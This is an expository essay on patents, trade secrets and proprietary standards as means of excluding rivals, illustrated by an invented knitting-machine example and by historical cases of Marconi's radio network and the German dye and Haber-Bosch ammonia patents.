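# Patents, trade secrets and standards as corporate means of excluding technological rivals

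## Patents, secrets and standards: how each keeps rivals out

A company that leads in a new technology can try to stay ahead by making a better product or by keeping others from making a competing one. To keep others out, it can patent its inventions, which lets it stop other companies from using them, and hide the know-how that makes them work. It can also control an interface, the technical rules by which other products connect to its own. Firms have used these tools for more than a century: Marconi in ships' radio, the German makers of dyes and ammonia, RCA in American broadcasting, the Bell System in telephones, IBM in computers and Xerox in copiers. In artificial intelligence (AI), the chip designer Nvidia and the developers of the most capable models use them today.

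In an invented example, a company called Alder sells a machine that knits seamless gloves. Alder holds a patent on the machine's new needle carriage. The needles last for years because Alder bakes them on a schedule that only a few of its staff know. The machine reads patterns in a file format that Alder designed, and most glove designers now use that format. Birch, a smaller company, wants to sell a rival machine.

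### Patents

A patent gives Alder the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing its invention, according to the USPTO, the agency that grants American patents. It does not give Alder permission to make the invention itself, and Alder may need a licence if its carriage builds on someone else's unexpired patent. The right is also territorial. *What is a Patent*, a US government guide, notes that an owner must apply in each country where it wants protection. Birch can therefore build its machine in a country where Alder never applied, but it cannot ship it to the United States.

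Showing that it never copied is no defense for Birch, because a patent applies even to a rival that invented the same thing independently. The Supreme Court made this point in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), a case about the border between patents and trade secrets.

In return for this right, the inventor has to publish the invention. The statute, which the USPTO reproduces in its manual for examiners, requires a description clear enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. The description must include the best method the inventor had in mind. According to the USPTO's *Enablement of Chemical/Biotechnical Applications*, the rule exists so that the public can use the invention once the patent expires. But the duty applies only to the application, so Alder can keep secret anything learned later in the factory about making carriages cheaply.

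American patents used to last 17 years from the date of grant. For applications filed on or after 8 June 1995, the term generally runs for 20 years from filing, according to the USPTO's *Patent Term* (2024). Patents in force on that date, or granted on earlier applications, got whichever term was longer. In the older cases, therefore, a slow application did not shorten protection. A patent filed in 1950 and granted in 1955 lasted until 1972, whereas a 20-year term from filing would have ended in 1970. Today the owner must also pay fees at 3½, 7½ and 11½ years after grant, or the patent lapses early. Because each patent expires separately, a firm that keeps patenting improvements can still hold rights over the current version of a product long after the first patent has expired.

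The patent office does not enforce patents, so Alder has to sue Birch in federal court, where it can ask for damages and an order to stop. Birch can answer that its carriage differs from what the patent claims, or that the patent is invalid, for example because somebody had already published the idea. Courts presume that a patent is valid, so Birch would have to prove the second argument. Anyone can also pay the USPTO to re-examine a patent against older patents and publications. Even so, weak patents can survive for years. The Court in *Kewanee* quoted an appeals judge's view that many companies would rather pay a modest royalty (a fee for using the invention) than contest a doubtful patent. Birch would bear the cost of the fight, while a win would free the carriage for every other entrant as well.

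If the patent is sound, Birch can look for a workaround, in this case a different carriage that does the same job. This may be cheap when only one patent is in the way. It gets much harder in a dense web of overlapping rights, which Shapiro (2001) describes in *Navigating the Patent Thicket*. According to Shapiro, a semiconductor maker can infringe hundreds of patents with a single product. Some of those patents may be granted only after the product is in large-scale production, when a redesign would be slow and costly. The patent owner can then demand far more than the invention was worth to the manufacturer at the design stage. Shapiro calls this holdup and notes that some companies stay out of a market for fear of it.

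A thicket also raises prices when every owner is willing to license. Shapiro traces the reasoning to the French economist Cournot, who in 1838 considered a brass maker that had to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. The same reasoning applies to knitting machines. Suppose that competing makers sell at cost plus royalties, and that mills would buy 100 machines a year with no royalty and one fewer for each $100 of royalty. An owner of all the needed patents earns most by charging $5,000 a machine, which sells 50 machines and brings in $250,000. If two owners hold the patents and set their royalties separately, and one charges *r*, the other does best by charging half of what remains below $10,000, or (10,000 − *r*)/2, so both charge about $3,333. The total royalty rises to $6,667, only 33 machines sell, and the owners together collect about $222,000, which leaves both buyers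 and patent owners worse off than under a single owner.

Patent owners can avoid blocking each other by cooperating. In a cross-licence, two owners let each other use their patents. The U.S. Supreme Court described the need for one in the *Line Material* case, where one manufacturer held the dominant patent and another held a patent on an improvement that depended on it, so nobody could lawfully use both without a deal. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents as a package. Shapiro's example is the Manufacturers Aircraft Association of 1917, which brought together the patents American aeroplane makers needed.

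Either arrangement can clear a patent thicket for its members while leaving outsiders blocked. A cross-licence is an exchange of patent rights, and Birch has no patents to offer. A pool helps Birch only if the members will license to outsiders at a price it can afford, and RCA's radio pool shows how much depends on the members' decision.

### Trade secrets

Alder's baking schedule is a trade secret. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines a trade secret as information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily learn it by proper means. Alder does not file or publish the schedule, and the protection has no expiry date. If someone steals the schedule, or an employee breaks a promise to keep it secret, Alder can sue for damages and a court order against its use.

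However, the law protects the secret only against improper means. The same statute expressly excludes independent discovery and reverse engineering from those means. Reverse engineering is studying a finished product to work out how it functions or how it was made. According to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook, every state's trade secret law permits it. So Birch can buy an Alder machine, cut up the needles and experiment with ovens until its own needles last as long. Birch can also hire Alder's engineers. A federal court can restrain a former Alder engineer who threatens to misuse the secret, but it cannot keep the engineer from taking a job at Birch merely because of what the engineer knows.

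*Kewanee* shows how trade secret law can stop former employees from helping a rival match, within months, technology that took years to develop. Harshaw, a chemical company, began research in 1949 on synthetic crystals for detecting radiation. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody had done before. Former employees formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, in or after August 1969, and by April 1970 Bicron had grown a 17-inch crystal too. The trial court barred the former employees from using 20 of the 40 secrets that Harshaw claimed, and the Supreme Court upheld Ohio's power to protect such secrets.

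The Court compared patent law to a barrier and trade secret law to a sieve, and called it a remote possibility that an inventor with a clearly patentable invention would rely on trade secrecy instead. Justice Marshall, who agreed only with the result, doubted this because a secret can outlast any patent. The facts of the case support Marshall, since Harshaw had not sought a patent on its processes even though, as Justice Douglas noted in dissent, they were patentable.

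The choice between a patent and secrecy depends largely on what rivals can learn from the product. A competitor who opens Alder's machine can see the carriage at once, so secrecy would protect it poorly. The baking schedule never leaves the factory, and a competitor may learn little about it from a finished needle. It therefore makes sense to patent the carriage and keep the baking schedule secret. The German chemical makers combined patents and secrecy in much this way.

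### Proprietary standards

Alder can get an advantage from its file format without a patent or a secret. Suppose that a mill owns 2,000 glove patterns in the format, and that redrawing each one for another machine would cost $20. Birch's machine then has to be $40,000 better or cheaper before the mill is indifferent between the two. A new mill with no patterns also has a reason to prefer Alder, because designers sell their work in the format that most mills can read. Each customer that Alder wins therefore makes its format a little more valuable to the next one, which economists call a network effect.

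A dispute between ski companies in Aspen, Colorado, shows the same thing without any technology. One company owned three of the area's four mountains and another owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket, until the larger company cancelled it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) recounts that the smaller company feared skiers would bypass its mountain and in effect offered to buy the larger company's tickets at the retail price. Its slopes were as good as before, but they were worth less to visitors because the ticket no longer covered the other three mountains.

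Birch's best reply is to make its machine read Alder's files. It can work out the format from sample files or make a clean-room copy, in which one team describes what Alder's software does and a second team, which has never seen Alder's code, writes new software from the description. Alder can respond by changing the format in its next release. New patterns then fail on Birch's machines until Birch catches up, and a mill that has to plan its production may not want to take that risk. Where the connection runs through equipment that the leading firm operates, as with a telephone network, the firm can refuse to connect a rival even if the rival's product is fully compatible.

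### An entrant that faces all three

Birch could probably deal with any one of these obstacles. It can design another carriage or wait for the patent to expire, try to rediscover the secret, and write a converter for the files. When Alder uses all three, solving one problem mostly brings Birch to the next. When the patent expires, Birch may lawfully build the published carriage, but its needles crack. It spends two years on ovens to get the needles right, and by then mills have twenty years of patterns in Alder's format.

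The three also differ in how long they last. A patent expires on a known date, while a secret can last indefinitely or leak at any time. A standard tends to get stronger as long as customers keep adopting it, so the most lasting benefit of an early patent can be a few protected years in which the owner builds up users. The risk for Alder is that customers' needs will change. If mills move to a machine that designs its own patterns, the old library and the format lose most of their value.

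### What antitrust law forbids

Antitrust law prohibits conduct that harms competition. In the United States, it does not forbid Alder to have a monopoly. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, a company may hold a monopoly and charge high prices, and breaks the law only if it gains or keeps that position by unreasonable methods. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 contains this ban. One unreasonable method is foreclosure, which means denying rivals the customers, inputs or connections they need to compete.

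The difficult cases are those in which a firm simply declines to help its rivals. In *Trinko*, rivals needed access to the electronic ordering system of Verizon, the local telephone company in New York, to fill their customers' orders, and many orders went unfilled. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the Sherman Act. It reasoned that a firm is generally free to choose whom it deals with, because forced sharing can weaken the incentive to build anything worth sharing and would leave judges to set prices and terms. The Court treated the Aspen case, which the smaller ski company had won, as close to the outer limit of liability. The larger company in that case had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement with the smaller one, and had refused to sell to it even at retail price.

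Alder is therefore fairly safe if it has never let other machines read its files, but in more danger if it opened the format, profited from that and then closed it to hurt Birch. *Trinko* is weaker authority for a firm that no regulator supervises, though. Verizon had already paid $3 million to the Treasury and incurred $10 million in liability to its competitors under regulators' orders, and the Court gave weight to that oversight. It accepted that antitrust has more to offer where there is no such oversight.

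### Consent decrees and compulsory licences

Many government antitrust cases end without a verdict. The U.S. Department of Justice can file a consent decree, a settlement that binds the firm once a federal court enters it. The Federal Trade Commission's equivalent is a consent order, which it enters in its own administrative proceeding, according to Collins's (2026) notes for a Georgetown law course. Since 1974 the Tunney Act has governed the approval of Justice Department settlements to protect the public interest, but it does not apply to the commission's (Collins, 2026, *The Consent Decree Approval Process*). The radio, telephone and computer decrees of the decades before 1974 did not go through that procedure.

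A settlement or judgment may include a compulsory licence, which requires a patent's owner to let others use it for free or for a limited royalty. Judges have been wary of making such licences free. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to cut all royalties to zero in one case because this looked inequitable without special proof, and it left open whether a court could ever do so. Even so, the Legislative Reference Service (1958), a research office for Congress, reported that some antitrust judgments barred owners from collecting any compensation. A firm that settles can also agree to terms that a court might hesitate to impose.

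A compulsory licence lets rivals use only what the patent covers. In Birch's case, that would be the carriage, but not the baking schedule or the file format. The best evidence of this limit comes from the Bell System, which a 1956 decree required to license its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017) that other companies then built more on Bell's inventions, but not in telephone equipment, where Bell was still its own main customer and refused to connect other makers' telephones.

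### Four questions for each case

Firms as different as a radio company and a chip designer can be compared on four points. The first is what the firm controlled, which may be patents, know-how, an interface or some mixture. The second is how it kept entrants out. It might sue them, decline to license, charge too much, keep its methods secret or withhold a connection. The third is what ended or weakened its control. Possible causes include expiry, a workaround, a court ruling, government action and a newer technology, and several may have acted at once. The fourth is how long the control lasted. A patent's legal term gives only a first guess, because a competitor may find a way round the patent within a year, or may still be unable to sell a machine long after the patent has expired.

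## Marconi: refusing to exchange messages with rival radio equipment

Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian inventor, brought his radio apparatus to Britain in 1896, and the company he formed the next year found its best market at sea. Telegraph cables could not reach a moving ship, but a radio set on board could send Morse code to the shore or to another vessel. Sister companies soon did the same work abroad, among them American Marconi, which the British parent controlled. Baker (1971), in *A History of the Marconi Company*, counts 70 ships with Marconi sets and 25 land stations by the end of 1902. Two years later the totals were 124 ships and 69 land stations.

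The Marconi companies hoped to turn this lead into a worldwide monopoly. They held important patents, but patent suits were expensive and uncertain. According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), they tried to secure the monopoly through their contracts.

### Contracts that cut off other systems

The Marconi company leased its sets to shipowners instead of selling them, and supplied operators under its own control. Its standard contract prohibited exchanging messages with any ship or station whose equipment the Marconi companies did not own, except to answer distress calls. Because the company owned the set and directed the operator, a captain had little chance of evading the ban.

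The ban hurt shipowners who chose another system, because the shore stations refused messages from ships that did not lease Marconi equipment. The usual range between ship and shore in those years was only 50 to 150 miles (Kruse 2002, *From Free Privilege to Regulation*), so a ship on a long voyage needed many stations along its route.

An invented example shows how each new Marconi station made rival sets less attractive to shipowners. Suppose each station a ship can call is worth £20 a year to the shipowner, and a rival set costs £100 a year less than Marconi's. If the route has eight Marconi stations and five rival ones, the Marconi set reaches three more stations, worth £60, so the owner does better with the rival set. If Marconi then opens three more stations, its set reaches six more than the rival's, worth £120, and the owner does better by switching to Marconi, although neither set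 has changed. If every station had to accept calls from every ship, both sets would reach all 16 stations and the rival would keep its full £100 advantage.

The American market was similar. The De Forest company, Marconi's only serious competitor there, leased its ship sets far more cheaply, but Howeth reports that nearly all its customers were vessels in the coastal trade. Atlantic liners needed stations on both sides of the ocean, and Marconi was much stronger on that route.

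An agreement with Lloyd's, the London insurance market, promised to extend the network further. Lloyd's ran signal stations around the world that reported ship movements, and in September 1901 it ordered Marconi equipment for ten of them. Wilfrid Blaydes, a Marconi supporter, put the total number of Lloyd's stations at more than 150 in *Mr. Marconi and His Critics* (1902), a letter in Electrical World and Engineer. He wrote that Lloyd's had chosen the Marconi system exclusively and that the agreement had fourteen years to run. The Marconi company's directors concluded that for at least that long their apparatus must count as the standard for the ships of all nations.

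### The company's defence

Marconi's side replied that its competitors wanted to use stations they had not paid for. Blaydes compared them to a stranger who taps a telephone company's line and demands a free connection to its subscribers. The comparison had some force in 1902. Marconi had built nearly all the stations that served merchant ships, and most of his companies were losing money. The backers of the German system, who complained loudest, had one commercial station and one liner by Blaydes's count.

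But the cost of the stations was a better reason to charge for their use than to refuse messages. The treaty that later settled the matter let each coast station collect a fee for every message. Such a fee would have paid for the service, but unlike the refusal, it would not have given shipowners a reason to lease Marconi's sets.

In 1904 the company's American lawyers also argued to President Theodore Roosevelt that different systems could not work together efficiently. A board Roosevelt had appointed to study government radio replied that the Navy had tested different makes of equipment together near New York without difficulty.

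According to *Beyond Marconi* (Bruton, 2012), the company's third argument was that exchanging messages with sets that infringed its patents would weaken any later suit against their makers. This worry was reasonable for exchanges the company chose to make, but it was a weaker objection to a legal duty to exchange messages, since obeying a law does not imply approval of a rival's equipment.

### The *Deutschland* incident

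In early 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the Kaiser's brother, sailed home from the United States on the liner *Deutschland*, which carried the German Slaby-Arco radio system. By Howeth's account, the ship sent the Marconi station at Nantucket a message thanking Roosevelt for his hospitality, and the station refused it because of the ship's equipment.

Marconi's defenders gave a different account. Blaydes wrote that the Nantucket operators, who worked for the *New York Herald*, had tried to reach the ship in breach of the newspaper's contract with Marconi, and had failed because the German set did not work well enough. Baker, a company employee, adds that Marconi's stations had orders to answer the ship because of its distinguished passenger. That is hard to reconcile with Blaydes's report at the time that the companies, when asked whether they would have let the *Deutschland* use their stations,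 said no without hesitation. Bruton thinks the German side most likely sent its messages deliberately to test the refusal.

Whichever account is right, the incident turned a commercial dispute into a diplomatic one. Germany proposed an international conference on radio at sea, in part because British companies already dominated the submarine cables and German firms wanted to sell radio sets. Howeth cautions that Germany might have supported a world monopoly if its own industry had been able to establish one.

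### The Berlin conferences and the duty to exchange messages

The first conference met in Berlin in August 1903. Its *Final Protocol, First International Radio Telegraphic Conference, Berlin, 1903* (1903) proposed that coast stations accept telegrams from ships at sea whatever system the ships used. Germany, the United States, France, Russia, Spain, Austria and Hungary supported the text as the basis for a treaty, but it was not binding.

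Britain and Italy were reluctant to accept the Berlin proposals. Italy had granted Marconi monopoly rights for fourteen years that January, and its delegates openly sided with the company. The British Admiralty had signed its own contract with Marconi eleven days before the conference opened. It agreed to pay £20,000 plus £5,000 a year for eleven years, and it accepted a ban on exchanging messages with other systems except in emergencies or war. Marconi's managing director, Cuthbert Hall, expected this contract to keep the government from accepting the proposals. Bruton argues that the British delegates cared less about protecting Marconi than about naval security and the lack of a British law regulating radio.

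In 1904 Parliament passed a law requiring anyone who ran a radio station in Britain, including Marconi, to hold a Post Office licence from 1 January 1905. The government also had its contracts with the company amended so that they would not prevent a treaty.

Marconi equipment had been operating since 1901 on the Nantucket lightship, an anchored vessel on the main route from Europe to New York. In 1904 the US government ordered its removal, and the Navy installed a station that would serve ships with any make of radio. American Marconi responded that ships with its equipment would not communicate with the new station.

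The second conference opened in Berlin on 3 October 1906 and lasted a month. Hall, whom neither Italy nor Germany would accept as an Italian delegate, attended as Montenegro's sole delegate. The American ambassador's report, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906), describes a dispute over two separate duties.

The first duty required ships and coast stations to exchange messages regardless of system. The United States insisted on it, and Germany worked closely with the American delegates. Britain accepted it on condition that a government could exempt particular stations if it opened others to serve the same area. This compromise let Britain and Italy sign the main treaty despite their Marconi contracts.

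The second duty was for ships to exchange messages with each other, and at first only the Americans supported it. A British delegate promised to fight them "tooth and nail". Britain then offered to accept the duty only for messages about saving life and property, and Germany suggested adding navigation. The Americans refused both compromises and won over nearly all the other delegations. To keep Britain in the treaty, the conference moved this duty into an additional agreement, which Britain and Italy did not sign.

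In 1907 a British parliamentary committee heard Marconi, Hall and their scientific adviser argue against ratifying the treaty. Most of the other witnesses favoured ratification, including Lloyd's, whose secretary testified that the exclusive contract, which had looked so valuable in 1901, was now causing Lloyd's problems. The committee recommended ratification by five votes to four.

Britain deposited its ratification on 30 June 1908. The duty to exchange messages between ship and shore took effect the next day, under Articles 3 and 22 of the *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1909). The United States, which had pushed hardest for the treaty, did not ratify it until 1912, but it passed its own Wireless Ship Act in 1910. From 1 July 1911, the act required large ocean-going passenger ships to carry radio sets that could exchange messages with other makers' equipment. A 1912 conference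 in London put the duty between ships into the main treaty, with effect from 1 July 1913. The refusal to serve other systems had therefore lasted less than a decade as a general policy, although the company was free to maintain parts of it for a few years longer.

### The tuning patent

Marconi's most important patent for the American market covered a method of tuning radios. In early sets the spark fed the aerial directly, producing a signal that died away quickly and spread over a wide range of wavelengths, so nearby stations interfered with each other. Marconi used two linked circuits in the transmitter and two in the receiver. One transmitter circuit stored energy and passed it to the aerial through a pair of coils, and the receiver reversed the process. When all four circuits were tuned to the same frequency, the signal travelled farther and a receiver could separate it from others.

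The United States granted this four-circuit patent in June 1904. American Marconi used it to object when the Navy bought tuned sets from other makers, and a federal court in New York upheld it in 1914. The physicist Louis Cohen found a way around the patent, at least for the receiver, by linking the circuits with condensers, which store electric charge, instead of coils. The Navy obtained the rights to his design in 1913.

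The Supreme Court made the final ruling in 1943, in a suit for damages that American Marconi had brought against the US government. It held the patent's main claims invalid because an American engineer, John Stone Stone, had described a similar four-circuit arrangement in an earlier application. Kruse notes that the Court did not have to rule on an older tuning patent by the British physicist Oliver Lodge, which a lower court had upheld. The decision also did not affect the earlier patent on which Marconi's reputation as a pioneer of radio rests.

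The ruling came too late to help anyone enter the market, since the four-circuit patent had expired in 1921.

### How the US Navy bought from rivals

The Navy was the largest American user of radio in these years. When it asked to buy Marconi sets in 1899, the company offered only its standard lease, and the Navy refused. It bought German sets instead and then turned to new American manufacturers, partly because it did not want to depend on a foreign supplier in wartime. Marconi relented in 1906 and began bidding for Navy contracts, alongside at least five American suppliers.

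The Navy's contracts required each manufacturer to defend the government against patent infringement claims. In 1911 the head of the Navy's radio division wrote that his bureau "cannot take cognizance of patents" and would keep buying until some authority ordered it to stop.

An act of 25 June 1910 let patent owners sue the government for reasonable compensation if it used their inventions without a licence. These suits went to the Court of Claims, a federal court for claims against the United States. In practice, patent owners could then get money from the government but could not stop it from using their inventions.

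This policy helped Marconi's competitors but hurt some other inventors. Reginald Fessenden, who worked in the United States, had invented a sensitive receiver. The Navy bought copies from the De Forest company, which could charge less because it had no research costs to recover. Fessenden won a suit against De Forest in 1905, yet Kruse reports that the Navy kept encouraging the company to supply the device and that Fessenden was never paid for it.

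The policy also failed to give the Navy all the equipment it wanted. By 1913 it was buying from only seven firms, and several made just one kind of apparatus because they lacked the patents for the rest. Only one firm, the American arm of a German company, could or would fully meet naval specifications. The Navy therefore began to design its own receivers.

The 1910 act also did not make clear whether it protected manufacturers who supplied the government. American Marconi sued one of them, Emil Simon, in September 1915 over the tuning patent. Two lower courts ruled that the company could claim only against the United States, and other manufacturers took this as permission to build whatever the Navy ordered. On 4 March 1918, during the war, the Supreme Court reversed the decision, and suppliers, now exposed to infringement suits, threatened to stop production.

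Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Acting Secretary of the Navy, responded within weeks with a letter accepting certain responsibilities for patent claims on the government's behalf. Congress closed the gap on 1 July 1918 with an act covering inventions "used or manufactured by or for the United States". A patent owner now had to seek compensation from the government and could no longer stop its suppliers.

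After the war, a government board examined 1,400 radio contracts, worth about $40.4 million, and in May 1921 recommended awards of almost $2.9 million, or about 7 per cent of what the equipment had cost. The largest recommended award, $1.25 million, was to American Marconi. The company had at first listed 350 patents as infringed but cut the list to four once it understood how the board would judge them. Howeth credits the board's fairness for this, but the cut also suggests that most of the 350 would not have stood up to close examination. Congress declined to pay on the board's recommendation and left the claims to the Court of Claims, where most owners eventually settled.

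### The deadlock over the three-element tube

Patents also stopped Marconi from making the most important new component in radio. John Ambrose Fleming, the company's scientific adviser, had invented a glass tube that could detect radio signals using two metal elements. Lee de Forest added a third. The three-element tube could amplify weak signals, and engineers later found that it could also generate steady radio waves, which made it useful in both receivers and transmitters.

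American Marconi owned the Fleming patent and sued De Forest's company, which countersued. In September 1916 a federal court ruled that De Forest's tube infringed the Fleming patent because it contained Fleming's two elements, and that Marconi infringed De Forest's patent if it added the third. Neither company could lawfully make the three-element tube without the other's consent, and any other company needed consent from both.

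The two sides could have ended the deadlock with a cross-licence but never agreed on one. During the war, the government's promises to its suppliers kept tubes in production for the armed forces but did not help the civilian market, and merchant ships still could not readily buy tubes in January 1920. The Supreme Court held the Fleming patent invalid in 1943, in the same decision that ruled against the tuning patent.

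### What weakened Marconi's position

The 1906 treaty did the most to end Marconi's refusal to exchange messages with rival equipment. It took away the advantage that each new Marconi station had given Marconi sets. The company could not avoid the treaty because it needed licences from the governments that signed it.

The treaty did not end the company's lead. American Marconi ran at a loss until 1911, throughout the years when it could refuse rival traffic. Its business improved only after its main American competitor, the successor to the De Forest company, collapsed following a fraud prosecution and a patent suit. American Marconi took over that firm's stations and ship contracts in 1912. Refusing rival traffic had helped the company gain customers, but patents and its competitor's misconduct did more for the American business.

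The Navy's purchases also gave other manufacturers a large customer that did not need Marconi's shore stations and that patents could not stop from buying their equipment. Some of these manufacturers developed equipment that Marconi did not have. The Federal Telegraph Company, for example, built transmitters that produced a continuous wave, whereas Marconi's spark sets sent bursts.

That made ageing technology the more serious threat by the 1910s. Howeth writes that Marconi equipment had changed little in a decade and that most engineers considered it obsolescent. He tells the story from the Navy's side, and Baker describes real advances in the same period, including a detector that tripled the speed of reception and a much better tuner. But these advances improved a spark system that was becoming obsolete. The company seems to have recognised this, since in 1915 it tried and failed to obtain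 General Electric's Alexanderson alternator, a powerful continuous-wave transmitter. When the Navy heard in 1918 that Marconi also wanted Federal's stations and patents, the Navy bought them for $1.6 million.

Litigation helped Marconi remove a competitor in 1912 and brought it compensation after the war, but the tube ruling shut it out of the technology that was replacing its own. By 1919 the company could not freely use the three-element tube. It also lacked the alternator, which the Navy did not want a British-controlled firm to have. That year American Marconi's owners sold the business to General Electric, which made it the core of RCA.

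## German dye and ammonia makers: patents backed by secret know-how

Before the First World War, a few German companies, among them BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, dominated the world market for synthetic dyes and many medicines. They made both from coal tar, a by-product of turning coal into coke, through long chains of chemical steps. Because they carried out these steps in their German plants, they could patent what they sold and still keep much of the method secret.

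German companies received 70 per cent of the American patents granted for synthetic organic (carbon-based) compounds between 1900 and 1910, according to *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012). They manufactured very little in the United States. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc* (1924), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware concluded that they used the patents to prevent an American dye industry from forming. It also blamed bribery and dumping (selling very cheaply to ruin a competitor). The court relied heavily on a report by the official who had seized the patents during the war, so its account is not neutral. But the United States did depend on Germany, which supplied 90 per cent of the indigo Americans used in 1914.

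### What the Haber-Bosch patents left out

The Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, is the best-known example of a patented process with secret parts. Ammonia is a raw material for fertiliser and explosives. Heat makes the two gases react faster, but it also breaks up the ammonia. High pressure counteracts this. A catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being used up, lets the process run at a lower temperature.

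The chemist Fritz Haber and a student, Robert le Rossignol, patented a laboratory process for making ammonia. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch*, it yielded about 15 per cent ammonia at 550°C and 175 times normal air pressure, with a catalyst of osmium and uranium. BASF took over the process and assigned Carl Bosch to scale it up. BASF says its first plant, at Oppau, started up on 9 September 1913. A year later the plant was making 40 tons a day, according to the DPMA, the German patent office.

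An outsider with the patents knew that the reaction worked and roughly under what conditions, but lacked a good industrial catalyst. After extensive experiments, the BASF chemist Alwin Mittasch had found one in 1911, made of iron with a few per cent of alumina and a little potash. Moser and Voena quote the industry historian Haynes as writing that BASF's patents described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail but "cleverly avoided particulars" about the catalysts and their preparation. Haynes may overstate this, since Travis (2021), in *First Steps*, believes that an American chemist later worked out a similar catalyst partly from German patents, though the chemist also had samples from the plant.

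The reactor was another problem because it had to hold hot hydrogen at about 200 atmospheres. Bosch built it from several types of steel that differed in their resistance to heat and pressure. According to BASF, modern reactors no longer need the special casing of the early ones because they use an alloy that withstands the hydrogen, but even small changes in operation can still put immense stress on the materials.

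The gas leaving the reactor contained only 5 to 8 per cent ammonia, so operators had to remove the ammonia and send the remaining gas back through it. They also needed cheap hydrogen and nitrogen, and Bosch listed obtaining them among the main problems to solve before anyone could build a plant.

BASF learned much of this after Haber had applied for his patent, so it could hold back a good deal without breaking any rule.

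### How the United States seized the patents

The British naval blockade stopped German dye exports, and the last shipment reached the United States in March 1915. Indigo rose from 20 cents a pound in 1914 to nearly 70 cents in 1917. American manufacturers now had customers, but German companies still owned the patents.

Congress dealt with this in the Trading with the Enemy Act of 6 October 1917, six months after the country entered the war. The act let American firms obtain licences under enemy-owned patents. Their payments went to the Treasury, which held the money in trust for the owners, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Farbwerke v. Chemical Foundation*. Amendments in 1918 allowed an official called the Alien Property Custodian to seize the patents and sell them.

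The Custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, sold Bayer's American business and about 1,200 patents to a single company, Sterling Products, in December 1918. According to the Third Circuit in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1925), the sale alarmed him because the buyer might sell the patents back to Germans after the war, and because an American monopoly would replace the German one if a single firm bought enough patents.

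Palmer's staff therefore worked out a plan with the dye manufacturers for a new company, the Chemical Foundation, which received its charter in February 1919. It would hold the patents and license them on equal terms to any qualified American firm. No licence could be exclusive, the government would pay nothing, and shareholders could receive no more than 6 per cent a year. In April 1919 the Foundation acquired about 4,700 patents, along with trademarks and copyrights, for $250,000, or a little over $50 a patent, which was roughly what it cost to obtain one.

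The next administration sued to undo the sale, objecting that the price was low and that Francis Garvan, Palmer's successor as Custodian, was also the Foundation's president. The government lost in the trial court in 1924 and on appeal in 1925. The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled for the Foundation in *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc.* (1926), holding that Congress could take enemy property without compensation. By the time of the appeal, the Foundation had licensed every applicant except one.

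### A licence without the know-how

Moser and Voena count 727 chemical patents that the Foundation licensed to 326 American firms between 1919 and 1926, mostly in the first four years. Many of these firms still could not make the products.

The Winthrop Chemical Company had Bayer's machinery and patents. It was supposed to produce 63 drugs, but the German supervisors were in jail or had been deported, and nobody who remained knew how to run the machines. In a 1923 court test, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make cinchophen, a gout drug, by following the German patents and failed.

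The case about the Foundation's sale produced more such evidence. The director of the US Public Health Service's laboratory had told Congress that the patents on salvarsan, a syphilis drug, omitted so much that a qualified chemist could not follow them. Even with excellent chemists, one large manufacturer had needed about 18 months to produce its first commercial batch. The court found that German chemical and drug patents in general had the same defect. It held that the Haber patents had no substantial value to Americans, although a witness said they were worth millions of dollars to their German owners.

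The Foundation had a strong interest in that finding, because its lawyers were defending a very low purchase price and needed the patents to look nearly worthless to an American buyer. But Winthrop's troubles also support the finding, and they do not depend on the lawyers' arguments.

The licences were still of some use. The Third Circuit cites official reports that American firms were making about 90 per cent of the dyes the country needed in 1920 and 93.5 per cent in 1922. By the end of 1919 they had added only about a hundred dyes to those they made before the war. These figures suggest that manufacturers first learned to make the dyes used in large quantities, but still could not make much of the German range.

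### Buying, copying and working around the secrets

Some firms tried to buy the missing knowledge. In November 1916 the chemical company Du Pont made an agreement with Levinstein, a British firm that had bought a confiscated Hoechst plant in Britain. Levinstein promised to share its secrets for making indigo, including what it had learned from the German plant. Even with instructions from a firm that had a working plant, Du Pont's first batches came out green, and the company needed several years of experiments to make indigo properly.

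After the First World War, according to Travis, BASF refused to license its Haber-Bosch ammonia process and used it as a bargaining tool, hoping to enter international business alliances and control the world market in nitrogen fertiliser.

In 1919 US officers visited Oppau, then under French occupation. They were not always welcome, but they made useful observations and brought back catalyst samples, which Travis thinks they probably took in secret. The samples went to the Fixed Nitrogen Research Laboratory, a government institution that had begun work in Washington that March. There Alfred Larson developed a catalyst similar to BASF's.

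The laboratory solved most of the problems of making ammonia in a little over five years. From 1924 it gave its results to any company that wanted them, and its staff supervised the building of the first commercial plant on its design, in Seattle. Companies also hired its chemists, including Larson, who went to Du Pont. But a plant of this design made only 3 tons a day, too little to produce fertiliser economically.

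Inventors in France and Italy found a workaround by using much higher pressure. The French inventor Georges Claude ran his process at 1,000 atmospheres. By 1920 Luigi Casale had developed an Italian process that ran at up to 850 atmospheres and raised the share of ammonia in the gas to between 15 and 18 per cent. A less active catalyst was good enough at that pressure. Casale also cooled the reactor's outer shell by sending the incoming gas along the inside of it, so that ordinary steel could withstand the strain. These choices made two of BASF's best-kept secrets, the catalyst and the special steel construction, much less important.

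Casale licensed his process widely from 1921, which gave other countries an alternative to negotiating with BASF. The British firm Brunner, Mond developed its own process. Du Pont acquired the American rights to Casale's process in 1927, after aggressive litigation. That was 14 years after Oppau opened and eight years after the Foundation bought the German patents.

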